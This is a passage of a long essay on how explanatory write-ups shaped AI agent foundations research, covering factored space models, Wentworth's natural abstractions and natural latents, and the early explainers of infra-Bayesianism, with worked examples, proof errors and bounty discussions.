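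Factored space models allow for such functions. The paper also covers the conditional case, which Wache left out of her post. Suppose we toss two independent coins and learn that they landed the same way up. Each coin's result now determines the other's, so the history of the first coin, given what we have learned, includes both coins.

The distinction between structure and coincidence, which readers had pressed Wache on, has a central place in the paper. Two fair coins provide the example. The first coin is independent of the XOR of the two, but only because the coins are exactly fair. (The paper makes the first coin slightly unfair, which in fact changes nothing. The second coin has to be unfair. If it lands on 0 in 51 per cent of tosses, the XOR is 0 in 51 per cent of cases when the first coin shows 0 and in 49 per cent when it shows 1.)

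Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if variables stay independent under every small enough change to the factors' probabilities, then they have separate histories. This makes precise what Wache explained with the program, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, who wanted a reason to believe that real data contain no coincidences.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Garrabrant conceived the theory and first proved its main theorem. Mayer recast the theory in its new form and found a more elegant proof. Wache wrote most of the paper, worked out how the models relate to Pearl's graphs, developed the examples, drew the figures and formalised proofs. Lang worked on the presentation of the main proof.

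Much of Wache's contribution was therefore the same kind of work as her post, and she returned to the comparison with Pearl, which she had gotten wrong the first time. This is the clearest case in agent foundations of a distiller going on to help develop the theory she had explained. It also meets the second test, since specialists built on the work with her.

Wache's case cannot show that writing the post made her a researcher. She was already at a programme that trains researchers, and had presumably been admitted because she seemed capable of research. Mayer co-wrote the same paper after posting a mathematical reformulation of the theory without any pictures. A fairer test would compare Wache with equally able participants who spent the same weeks on something else, but nobody has made that comparison. There is also no evidence that anyone who read the illustrated post went on to work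 on factored sets.

### Two ways to define an abstraction

Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is instead about why we divide the world into the concepts we do. He hypothesizes that a wide range of learners, including people and AI systems, converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. Some support comes from babies, who can learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must have narrowed down what it could mean before they heard it.

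A turning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but a few quantities, such as its speed of rotation, capture nearly everything about it that matters to someone standing a few feet away. Wentworth described what is special about these quantities in two ways. The first is redundancy. We can work out the gear's speed from any small patch of it, but we can't work out one atom's jiggling from a distant patch. The second is relevance at a distance. The speed affects things far from the gear, while noise soon drowns out the effects of the jiggling.

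He argued that the two descriptions pick out the same information, and writing up the argument took him about two months.

A hypothetical example shows why the descriptions should agree. A long line of clerks copies a record, each working from the previous clerk's copy. The record contains a name, which every clerk copies perfectly, and a tick or a cross, which each clerk gets wrong one time in ten. The mark matches the original 90 per cent of the time after one copy, about 66 per cent after five, and about 51 per cent after twenty, which is barely better than a guess. A clerk far down the line can therefore learn almost nothing about the original except the name.

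We can test the records for redundancy by erasing one clerk's record, replacing it with a random draw that fits all the others, and repeating this with one clerk after another. The name comes back unchanged every time because every other record contains it. The marks gradually drift until they contain no information about what the clerks first wrote. The name, which is the part that travels, is therefore also the redundant part.

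### The 2023 review

Wentworth developed these ideas over several years in many posts. In 2023 Lang, Jenner and Chan published a long review of them, after checking with Wentworth that they understood his views. Jenner wrote most of it and divided the programme into nine claims. Some are about convergence, such as the claims that most learners use some of the same abstractions and that these form a roughly discrete set. Others are about the mathematics of redundancy. Learners could converge on the same abstractions even if redundancy were the wrong way to describe them, though people sometimes conflate the two kinds of claim.

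Chan wrote out a full proof of what Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, after the children's game. When each stage in a chain depends only on the stage before, the amount of information about the start can never increase. It must therefore level off, after which later stages pass on what remains almost without loss. The clerks' record is a simple example, in which the name remains.

Lang did the same for a theorem about systems with many loosely connected parts. If a few numbers summarise all the information such a system contains about its underlying parameters, then most of the system follows a distribution from a mathematically convenient family that includes the bell curve. Wentworth had hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to distributions of this kind. He told the three that his proof was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80 per cent chance the claim was wrong too.

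The review is less successful with Wentworth's two descriptions of an abstraction. It argues that whatever remains relevant at a distance is part of the redundant information, but it doesn't argue the converse. Its reason is that a summary we can read from any sufficiently distant stage won't change if we redraw a single variable. This argument is only a sketch, and the three were not sure that anyone could turn it into a proof.

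They also found gaps in the theory itself:

- It measures how much information two learners share but ignores how they store it. One learner's concept could be a scrambled version of another's, with exactly the same information but no practical way to unscramble it.
- The results depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position then reveals which side both are on, so that fact is redundant. We could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, and the redundancy disappears.
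- The theorems are about infinite distances, but most useful concepts apply at moderate ones. The speed of a gear matters across a room and is irrelevant in another galaxy.

They were also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. They doubted his claim that the core theory was 80 per cent settled.

Wentworth accepted most of this. He said he had spent the past month or two on storage and finite distances, and that he had been overexcited when making one of the claims they quoted. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physical influences are local and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One reviewer was sceptical and again gave the example of the centre of mass, which is a reasonable description but not a local one.

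He also defended his informal style. He thought it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalism, and he was trying to find the truth quickly rather than make his work easy to defend. The three had pointed out that he was relying on mathematicians who hadn't turned up. The two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone formalised them.

This exchange is good evidence on the fourth test, that a distillation should expose errors and weaknesses. The three turned two sketches into theorems, made a failed proof public and showed which claims had no proof. But Wentworth already knew about the failed proof and was working on two of the gaps, so they probably helped his readers more than they helped him. One reader kept going back to the review because it was the first single post that made people understand the hypothesis. Another was still confused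 about what "most cognitive systems" meant.

One of the reviewers later called the review a very good summary but was less sure it had been useful. It was partly meant to correct an overly rosy picture among junior researchers, and people had since lost interest in the subject. The reviewer also regretted not making clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth was than they were.

The case provides little evidence about recruitment. At least one of the three had already published academic papers, and Lang took part as a member of a SERI MATS cohort. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the subject and names four people, none of them Lang, Jenner or Chan. Lang later worked on *Factored space models*, but, like Wache, he may have been going into research anyway.

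### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work, mostly with David Lorell, has a much simpler central result than the theory the three reviewed. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure of finding her concept in Bob's model, whatever his model is like.

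Her latent has to meet two conditions. It must be redundant, meaning that the agents can work it out from any one part of what they observe. It must also account for everything the parts have in common, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing about one part from another. The unknown bias of a die meets only the second condition, because it explains what many rolls have in common but can't be worked out from a single roll. The temperature of a gas meets both. We can work it out from either of two widely separated regions, and once we know it, we learn nothing about one region from the detailed state of the other.

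The proof is short. Bob's latent, whatever it is, must also account for everything the two regions have in common, so the regions are independent once we know it. Alice can read the temperature from either region, so given Bob's latent, the temperature must be independent of itself. This is possible only if the temperature no longer varies once we know Bob's latent, which means that his latent determines it.

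These conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his latent. If Alice's concept has to follow from every latent he could choose, it has to follow from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This result doesn't need an infinite distance, which closes one gap from the 2023 review, but the others remain. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents must agree on how to divide their observations into parts. Their theorem also guarantees only that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's, and that function might be impossible to compute in practice.

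Wentworth and Lorell arrived at the version in *Natural Latents* partly by explaining the idea again. In the post announcing it, they call a paper they had written about a year earlier "mediocre". That paper used stochastic latents, where each observation tells us as much about the latent as all the observations together but need not settle its value, and this required a confusing caveat throughout. The new version uses deterministic latents, where each observation does settle the value. They had known this would be simpler but worried that it would apply to fewer real cases. In a March 2025 draft, they still ask when one agent can faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's. By September, they ask only whether one agent's latent is a function of the other's.

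The theory's inventors wrote this distillation themselves, and doing so changed which definition they treat as central. They say the new post is probably the best place for a mathematical reader to start.

### A bounty and a failed proof

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theory has to work when its conditions hold only approximately. For example, if someone tosses the same biased coin in two batches of 1,000, the same side will nearly always come up more often in both. In June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth showed by counterexample that the approximate theory does not work as he had hoped. He added a partial repair the next month, with an error bound he described as mediocre.

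Another problem was how stochastic and deterministic latents relate. Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data, but deterministic ones, which Wentworth and Lorell discuss in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, give the better guarantee. They conjectured that wherever there is an approximate stochastic latent, there is also a deterministic one with an error of similar size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

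This bounty was much easier to judge than Jacob's offer for a readable version of Wentworth's earlier proof, because a proof is either valid or not. Checking a proof was still hard. In August 2025 the two posted a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but they later added a note that one step was invalid and that they could not repair it.

Wentworth and Lorell had also published a related result about resampling, the test that redraws one variable at a time. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong. They had found a counterexample, which led them to the mistake in the proof, and they confirmed it with exact algebra software. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples but had attributed them to rounding errors. For a time Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to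 a large part of their theory.

About two weeks after learning of the mistake, Lorell (2025) published a replacement that measures errors differently and preserves both conditions for a natural latent. A new proof of the conjecture followed in August 2026. The exact result about Alice and Bob was unaffected because its short proof uses no approximations.

Gillen and Harwood were checking a new theorem rather than introducing it. Wache's pictures made factored sets much easier to learn, but she left out the proofs, and an explainer who does that is unlikely to find a mistake in them.

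## Infra-Bayesianism and its first explainers, 2020–2022

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism in August 2020, and at least five other people tried to explain it over the next two years. The starting idea was fairly easy to convey, but the rule for learning from evidence, which brings in much of the hard mathematics, was more difficult.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

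Kosoy and Appel deal with non-realizability, where the true world is not among an agent's hypotheses, by letting a hypothesis describe one part of the world and leave the rest open.

Kosoy often uses the example of a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits. An agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits, so a Bayesian agent might treat the odd ones as tosses of a fair coin. Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a wrong guess about the odd bits can stop the agent from learning the truth about the even ones.

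Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a third of the odd bits are 1s. One hypothesis correctly predicts that every even bit is 0 but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. A second gives the right probabilities for the odd bits but gives each even bit a 1 in 25 chance of being a 1. The second hypothesis gains slightly more on the odd bits than it loses on the even ones. After 2,000 bits, an agent that started with no preference between them will typically favour the second by several million to one, even though every even bit it has seen was a 0.

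With a credal set, the agent doesn't have to guess. The set for this example contains every probability distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, with any probabilities for the odd bits. Economists and decision theorists already used such sets, under the name of imprecise probability. The sets are normally convex, meaning they include every mixture of their members. For a single yes-or-no event, a convex set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

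The agent scores each policy, or complete plan of action, by its worst case. If *C* is the credal set, then

value of a policy = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the policy's expected utility under *P*

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution Murphy. Including mixtures in the set makes no difference to the values, because a mixture of two distributions can't be worse for a policy than the worse of the two.

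This pessimism guarantees the agent at least the worst-case expected value if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. Filan asked Kosoy what would go wrong if the agent averaged over the set instead. She answered that averaging leaves a single distribution, which makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian with no guarantee in a world that its prior doesn't match. But if the set is very wide, the worst case may be so bad that the infra-Bayesian guarantee is of little use.

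An infra-Bayesian agent usually has several credal sets, each representing one hypothesis, and gives each an ordinary probability. It finds a policy's worst case within each set, then averages the results using those probabilities. This partly answers the worry that remote disasters would paralyse such an agent. A commenter imagined a gambler choosing between slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling. Suppose the gambler gives 95 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the machines will behave normally and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whichever machine the gambler picks, so that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. But a gambler who puts the meteor and normal play into one credal set will plan for the meteor.

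### Why updating is hard

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is right.

Before the draw, the agent can work out what each plan guarantees. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. Exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, so this plan wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

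The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, the drawn ball must be red, so a bet on black now guarantees nothing. A bet on red still guarantees 1/3, the probability of red if all 60 are black. The agent switches to red, although it had already allowed for this observation in its plan.

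Updating each distribution separately discards information about how well each one predicted the evidence and what the agent stood to gain if the ball had been yellow. That potential gain made black the safer plan, because every yellow ball that replaces a black one also pays 1.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both. For each distribution, the agent crosses out the case that didn't happen but doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It then adds a constant equal to the expected payoff from the case it crossed out. The table compares the two methods for three possible urns.

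| Black balls | Yellow balls | Black, separate update | Red, separate update | Black, infra-Bayesian | Red, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst case | | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the urn with 60 yellow balls, for instance, a bet on black has no chance of winning, but the constant is 60/90, so the total is 2/3. The worst cases are the same as before the draw, and the agent keeps to its plan. (In general the agent also rescales the whole set at the end, so that a certain payoff of 1 still has a value of 1. Here it doesn't need to.)

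Theorists call this property dynamic consistency. Its drawback is that a payoff the agent can no longer receive still affects its choice. If a yellow ball paid nothing, the plan to bet on black would guarantee 0 and the plan to bet on red would guarantee 1/3, so the agent would bet on red. The right bet differs between the two versions even though the urn and the evidence are the same. An infra-Bayesian therefore can't update its beliefs without also considering its goals and what it would have done in other circumstances.

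The urn is a version of a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, and economists had studied how to update in it well before 2020. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) opens with the same problem in an urn of 120 balls. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, by the same two economists, uses an urn of 90 balls and proposes dynamically consistent rules for a wider class of preferences.

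Kosoy also credits Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) with a rule equivalent to infra-Bayesianism's update rule. The paper discusses more than one rule, so she presumably means only one of them. By her account, it represents beliefs as a ranking of possible actions and does not use the sets and constants that she and Appel introduced. She considers infra-Bayesianism new mainly because it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward.

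### The August 2020 sequence

The original sequence of posts began as a distillation. Appel, who writes on the forums as Diffractor, thought Kosoy's scattered posts about an earlier idea, incomplete models, deserved one short write-up. But the idea failed when the two of them worked through the details. Kosoy then found the mathematics that replaced it, and the project grew for five months, as they recount in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020).

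This does very well on the fourth test for a distillation, whether it exposes errors in the original. However, readers never got the short write-up, and they now had a new theory to understand.

Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems. Appel filled in her proof sketches and wrote the text. Three other people commented on drafts or helped edit them, and Appel said that one of them, Alex Mennen, made the posts much more comprehensible. Even so, Appel warned readers that the sequence had "the math textbook issue", meaning that each new concept depended on the ones before and nobody could read it all in one sitting. He invited people to a group reading on a chat server, where he and Kosoy could answer questions and hoped to find collaborators.

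Two long technical posts followed the introduction, one on the basic mathematics and the other on decision theory, with the proofs in separate posts. Readers could skip the proofs, but they still needed a fair amount of measure theory and functional analysis to follow the definitions, because Kosoy and Appel allow infinitely many possible outcomes.

The notation was almost all new. An infradistribution, which takes the place of a probability distribution, is a set of what Kosoy and Appel call a-measures. Each a-measure combines probabilities that need not add up to 1 with a constant like the one in the urn example. The pair also define sa-measures, which allow negative probabilities as long as the constant is large enough to outweigh them. Newcomers meet these negative probabilities in the introduction, although Kosoy and Appel explain that they are used only in intermediate steps and that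 readers can ignore them.

In their own example of the updating problem, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side it saw and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them.

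The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Saying "heads" when the coin shows heads guarantees only 0.25. But once the agent has seen heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so they look equally good. Kosoy and Appel restore the difference by adding what tails would have contributed to the agent's average, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is then 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", as before.

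This example is correct and short, but the urn is a better illustration because it leads a careless agent to reverse its plan, while the coin leads it only to a tie. The coin example also requires readers to trust the arithmetic, since few will have any intuition about REVERSE HEADS.

The introduction also contains a device that most of the later explainers adopted. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers the agent an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000, and the agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Agents who take one box end up rich, but a worst-case reasoner who doesn't know what the predictor did would take both, since that guarantees at least $1,000 and the opaque box could be empty.

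Kosoy and Appel's solution is the Nirvana trick. The agent assumes it will receive an infinite reward if the predictor is ever wrong. Murphy tries to minimize the agent's reward, so he never chooses a wrong prediction. That leaves two possible outcomes, $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. Since the predictor is never wrong, the agent never observes anything that contradicts its assumption.

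One reader named the sequence as their favourite work in agent foundations from 2020, "without actually understanding it", and hoped that brave people would help to digest it. Looking back on the sequence, Appel thought he could now explain much of the material better from scratch. The Nirvana trick, for example, had seemed a strange hack that happened to work, but he and Kosoy had since found that it followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. (They now recommend a different introduction.)

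Appel had also written a set of exercises from which a reader could reinvent much of the theory. He believed people would learn more from these than from the old posts. But he wanted someone to test them all before he published them, and few people had worked through enough of them to tell him which were too hard. In the meantime he kept sending them to anyone who asked.

### A map of the theory

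Adam Shimi (2021) published the first outside explanation, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January. He thought Kosoy and Appel were good at providing intuitions, and he attributed the sequence's difficulty to the theory's complexity and its unstated links with earlier research. He wanted to give readers a map so they could explore the sequence without getting lost.

Shimi begins with the assumptions behind the research, which help readers decide whether to study infra-Bayesianism. Readers have a reason to study it if they want mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe and expect those guarantees to come from a theory of reinforcement learning. Otherwise, they may not. The sequence gives less help with this decision, which matters a great deal to readers about to spend several days on functional analysis.

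His best simplification is to allow only a finite number of outcomes. An a-measure is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome and one for the constant. In the urn example, if all 60 unknown balls are yellow, the list after the update is 1/3 for red, 0 for black and 2/3 for the constant. To value a bet, the agent multiplies the number for each colour by what the bet pays on that colour, then adds up the results and the constant. The reader needs only school arithmetic and loses very little of the idea.

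Shimi left out nearly all the proofs but went through the defining conditions of an infradistribution one by one. He admitted that he didn't know exactly where one of them mattered. Kosoy and Appel answered his questions and commented on the post, and Appel gave him a geometrical picture of the theory, in which each a-measure is a straight line above a curve. Shimi's work thus resembled that of an adjunct distiller, a role Wentworth proposed more than a year later.

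Shimi's post is still demanding. He recommended between two hours and a whole afternoon for a detailed reading, and the last part, on different kinds of dependence between an agent's policy and its environment, is nearly as dense as the original. The post also misdescribes a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, saying that the predictor fills the second box for an agent that would take both, when it should leave that box empty. No one corrected this on the Alignment Forum, where the post has no comments. A later explainer drew on his work, but there is little other evidence of what readers learned from the post.

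### The interview and the newsletter

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, interviewed Kosoy in March 2021 to make the theory easier to understand. He hoped the episode would provide context for the sequence without replacing it.

Filan devotes the first part of the interview to the theory's purpose, asking Kosoy to explain embedded agency, decision theory and Newcomb's problem before she defines any new mathematics. She also describes counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $100, and if it lands tails, the predictor pays $1 million, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 after heads. Such a person has an expected gain of about $500,000, but after seeing heads they have an obvious reason to refuse. Kosoy later uses this case to show why an agent can't just update each distribution separately.

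When they reach the mathematics, she starts with credal sets and says they are enough for the basic intuition. She describes the constant as a record of the expected utility in situations that didn't happen, and the reduced probabilities as a record of how likely the agent originally thought it was to reach its present situation. She mentions sa-measures only when Filan asks about them and calls them a technicality.

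Filan also pressed Kosoy on points he didn't follow, including the problem with two transparent boxes, which defeats the simple Nirvana trick. The predictor may wrongly expect the agent to take both boxes if the second is full, and so leave it empty. The agent then never sees the second box full, so nothing exposes the mistake or triggers the infinite reward. Murphy can therefore choose this wrong prediction. She proposed adding a small random chance that the agent does something it didn't intend.

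Filan couldn't see how this would help, because a random slip might make the wrong prediction come true. Kosoy went through the order of events again. The predictor guesses what the agent intends to do, chance may then change the action, and the resulting action determines whether the box is full. A wrong guess about the agent's intention now has some chance of being revealed, so Murphy avoids it. Filan said this made sense, though Kosoy herself found the solution a little hacky.

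One of the listeners was Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research. He credited the interview with finally helping him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it. His summary is the clearest early account of the update rule, which he builds up by trying simpler versions and showing how each one fails.

Suppose distribution A gave the evidence a probability of 50 per cent and distribution B only 1 per cent. Shah first multiplies each distribution by the probability it gave the evidence, so that B counts for less. If an action is worth 0.8 under both (my own illustrative figure), the results are 0.4 for A and 0.008 for B. But an agent that looks for the worst case now considers only B, the distribution that the evidence has nearly refuted. Shah fixes this by adding each distribution's expected value from the cases that didn't happen. If those cases were also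 worth 0.8, both totals return to 0.8, and B no longer determines the worst case.

When Shah posted a draft, Kosoy pointed out that other people had already used imprecise probability in decision theory, and that a world can be too complex for an agent to model even if the agent stands outside it. Neither correction concerned his account of the mathematics. Shah clearly passed the first test of understanding, which is whether a reader can restate the idea.

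Shah was less sure that the theory was right. He saw nothing that forced the agent to assume the worst, and suggested that best-case reasoning might give the same results. It does for Newcomb's problem, if the agent imagines an infinite punishment for a wrong prediction instead of an infinite reward. Kosoy replied that only worst-case reasoning gives a guarantee, since an agent that counts on the best distribution in its set may do far worse under the true one. Shah accepted this, but still wondered whether a set of distributions could describe both what an agent knows and how cautious it is. He said he did not yet understand the theory very well.

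### Why the interview worked

Several people found the podcast interview easier than the posts. One of them, who had commented on Abram Demski's job advertisement, planned to distil the transcript further. Another copied a paragraph they found especially enlightening into a post of their own.

Filan had read the posts and took over much of the interpretive labour, which probably helped. He stopped Kosoy at unfamiliar terms, asked what each idea was for and repeated her answers in simpler words. Listeners could also hear from Kosoy which definitions were technicalities, something readers of the sequence had to guess.

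Conversation also makes people less worried about precision. Kosoy at one point mixes up the odd and even bits, but it is still obvious what she means. The same slip in a formal definition could take a reader an hour to sort out. Hearing the conversation was probably less important, since some people used the transcript.

The comparison with the posts isn't quite fair, though. Shah and the first commenter had both tried the written material before, so the interview may have clarified things they already half knew. Listeners also had an easier task, since they didn't have to check a theorem or work out an update.

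Filan interviewed Kosoy again in April 2022, about a follow-up called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Filan had asked people what they wanted to know and found that many were putting off the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. Demski mentioned that someone had asked on the forum whether the physicalism post had been overlooked.

Filan began with his own summary of the update rule, which used no mathematics. He said that if he wants to do something tomorrow in the event that the sun is shining, he should still want to do it when he wakes up and sees the sun. This property is called dynamic consistency.

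To explain infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy imagined someone throwing a towel over an AI system's camera. If the system describes the world only through its own observations, it may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because "all pixels black" is a simple pattern in its observations. A physicist would reject this idea because nothing in physics singles out that camera. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent instead describes the universe from outside and then searches that description for places where its own program is running.

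### Two explanations from 2022

Jan Kirchner posted an elementary version of infra-Bayesianism in 2022, meant to need only high-school mathematics. He replaced the abstract spaces with pictures of someone looking for a phone in a dark room. The person has two rival guesses about where the phone is, each drawn as a curve, and then sees a blinking light. Kirchner shows how the update changes both curves.

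Kirchner's update depends on a function *g*, which he describes as how much the agent cares about things that the evidence has made unlikely. When *g* is 0, the curves change much as they would under Bayes' rule, but when *g* is 1, the curve that predicted the evidence badly grows sharply. He concludes that this is a very cautious way to reason, suitable when rare events could be catastrophic.

In the urn example, *g* is simply what the agent would have received if the evidence had turned out differently, so *g* = 1 corresponds to the game in which yellow pays 1, and *g* = 0 to the one in which yellow pays nothing. Kirchner's conclusion is also misleading. A distribution with a large expected payoff in the outcomes that didn't occur gets a large constant, which raises its total and makes it less likely to be the worst case, so it tends to have less influence on the agent's choice. His pictures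 can't show this because he left out the worst-case rule.

Kirchner said he hadn't understood even the first part of Kosoy and Appel's motivation for the constant, although he had read it at least twice. One reader was much more confused after reading his post and wanted him either to stick to the intuitions or to define his terms. Kirchner agreed that he had explained them badly. He had left out the measure theory to keep the post from becoming a slog, but kept the equations that depended on it.

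In May 2022, another volunteer posted a distillation about realizability and decision theory that drew on Shimi's distillation. It starts with a world of two bits and moves to the game *Minecraft*, whose worlds are far too large for a player to hold in mind. The writer explains credal sets and worst-case reasoning, and uses the Nirvana trick to solve Newcomb's problem in full, with a table pairing every policy with every prediction.

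The writer does the same for the transparent boxes, with $1 in one and possibly $100 in the other. The agent prefers to take only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty. Under the simple Nirvana trick, this policy guarantees only $1, the same as always taking both. If the predictor errs at random 1 per cent of the time, the guarantee rises to $99.01. Filan needed several attempts to clarify this point in conversation, but a reader can check the written explanation line by line.

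One reader, who had previously stayed away from the theory because of its mathematics, found the post fantastic and said that infradistributions now felt intuitive, a bit like probabilities that are intervals. That is a fair restatement of the simple case. Another asked how the agent decides which environments to include, since including every possible one would make it behave as if it lived in the worst possible world. A third objected to the claim that an agent can't contain a model of itself, pointing out that programs can print their own code and that a compressed description of a large world may fit inside a small agent. The difficulty remains, because not every world can be compressed, but the post had made its argument sound more general than it is.

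The distillation leaves out updating and the constants that go with it. The writer defined an infradistribution as a convex set of probability distributions and gave the more general definition only when a commenter asked. The distillation mostly covers imprecise probability and the Nirvana trick, so readers learn little about why Kosoy and Appel needed so much new mathematics.

This omission may have mattered less than it seems to. In the discussion under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy doubted that the update rule had been necessary, and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. She had only begun to work on those, and her early results suggested that they might need an even narrower kind of set than the simple convex ones. Physicalism seemed to need a broader kind, so nobody yet knew which version of the theory a newcomer should learn.

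## A hired explainer and a cash bounty for infra-Bayesianism, 2022–2023

Infra-Bayesianism was still changing in 2022, but people were already willing to pay for a better explanation of it. They first hired someone to explain it, then offered a cash prize a year later. The prize is much easier to judge because its sponsor published the rules, the amount and his reasons for the award, while the outcome of the job is mostly private.

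### The job

On 23 March 2022, Abram Demski advertised for someone who could fully understand the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, had good judgement about how to explain mathematics and was a good editor. A background in reinforcement learning theory would be a bonus. He expected the hire to write new explanations from the ground up, help with a textbook and a sheet of exercises, and edit other posts. He had not settled the details and did not state a salary.

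Few people have all these skills, and most of those who do could be doing research instead. One commenter wanted to also require a decent understanding of AI alignment, because much of the value of a new explanation would come from showing people with other approaches what the theory was for.

The next day, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with an online community of category theorists, who study abstract mathematical structures. He told them that AI safety had a few advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. He also noticed that the advertisement said little about the theory itself. He thought category theorists might find flaws in the theory's abstractions while explaining it.

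### Salaries, bounties and a wiki

Someone replying to Demski suggested a bounty. An earlier bounty had seemed to work for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

Another commenter answered that bounties suit small, varied contributions. The commenter would not take on a project as long and difficult as Demski's for the chance of a prize, particularly one awarded on somebody's subjective judgement. They suggested dividing the project into tasks of up to two weeks, such as applying the theory to a problem and working out why it did better or worse than existing tools. Demski could pay bounties for those tasks and then offer jobs to the people who did them well.

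The same commenter guessed that a few hundred hours of such work might cost $50,000 to $100,000. For 300 hours, that is $167 to $333 an hour. The commenter knew this sounded crazily high, but argued that AI safety had more money than talent, and that people who expected disaster within a decade or two should spend the money soon.

Someone else objected to requiring one person to understand the whole theory before publishing anything. Several decent explanations already existed, and volunteers could combine and polish them on a wiki and add answers scattered through comment threads. This would have saved each new explainer from starting again. But a wiki on this subject still needs someone who can recognise a wrong edit, and Arbital had found very few people willing to write without pay.

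Other, cheaper suggestions included a page of frequently asked questions, a recorded talk and a document consisting only of examples. One reader thought a single puzzle from the original sequence could fill a post for bright high-school students. The writer would explain why the puzzle matters, show how other methods fail, and then slowly apply the theory to reach the intuitively right answer.

In a separate discussion, someone who had apparently seen the same advertisement refused to fill in the application form. They wrote that an employer could find a bright, idealistic PhD student to do the job "for peanuts", but offered to work through the theory independently and try to produce a sensible explanation with examples for a retainer of perhaps £2,000 a month.

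### Exercises and videos

A reader later asked whether anyone had been hired through the advertisement and whether that person had produced anything. The whole reply was "Yes", with no mention of who was hired or what they had produced.

The job may have gone to Jack Parker, who helped produce a set of exercises and a series of videos within six months of the advertisement, but he and Connall Garrod did this work on a summer research fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with Alexander Appel as their mentor. Brittany Gelb is another possibility. Parker and Garrod thanked her for contributing to the videos, and LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists several introductory posts she published in 2025, but neither fact shows that she held the job.

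*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), the first sheet of the exercises, came out on 1 September 2022. Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added definitions, proof sketches and commentary to Appel's problems.

The sheet leads readers to the theory's fundamental theorem, which connects two ways of describing a belief: the set of a-measures from the original sequence, and a list of the worst-case value of every possible bet.

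An example shows the connection. Suppose the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent, and a bet pays *x* if it rains and nothing otherwise. If *x* is positive, the worst case is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the bet is worth 0.3*x*. If *x* is negative, meaning the agent pays when it rains, the worst case is 60 per cent, and the bet is worth 0.6*x*. On a graph, these values form two straight lines that meet at zero.

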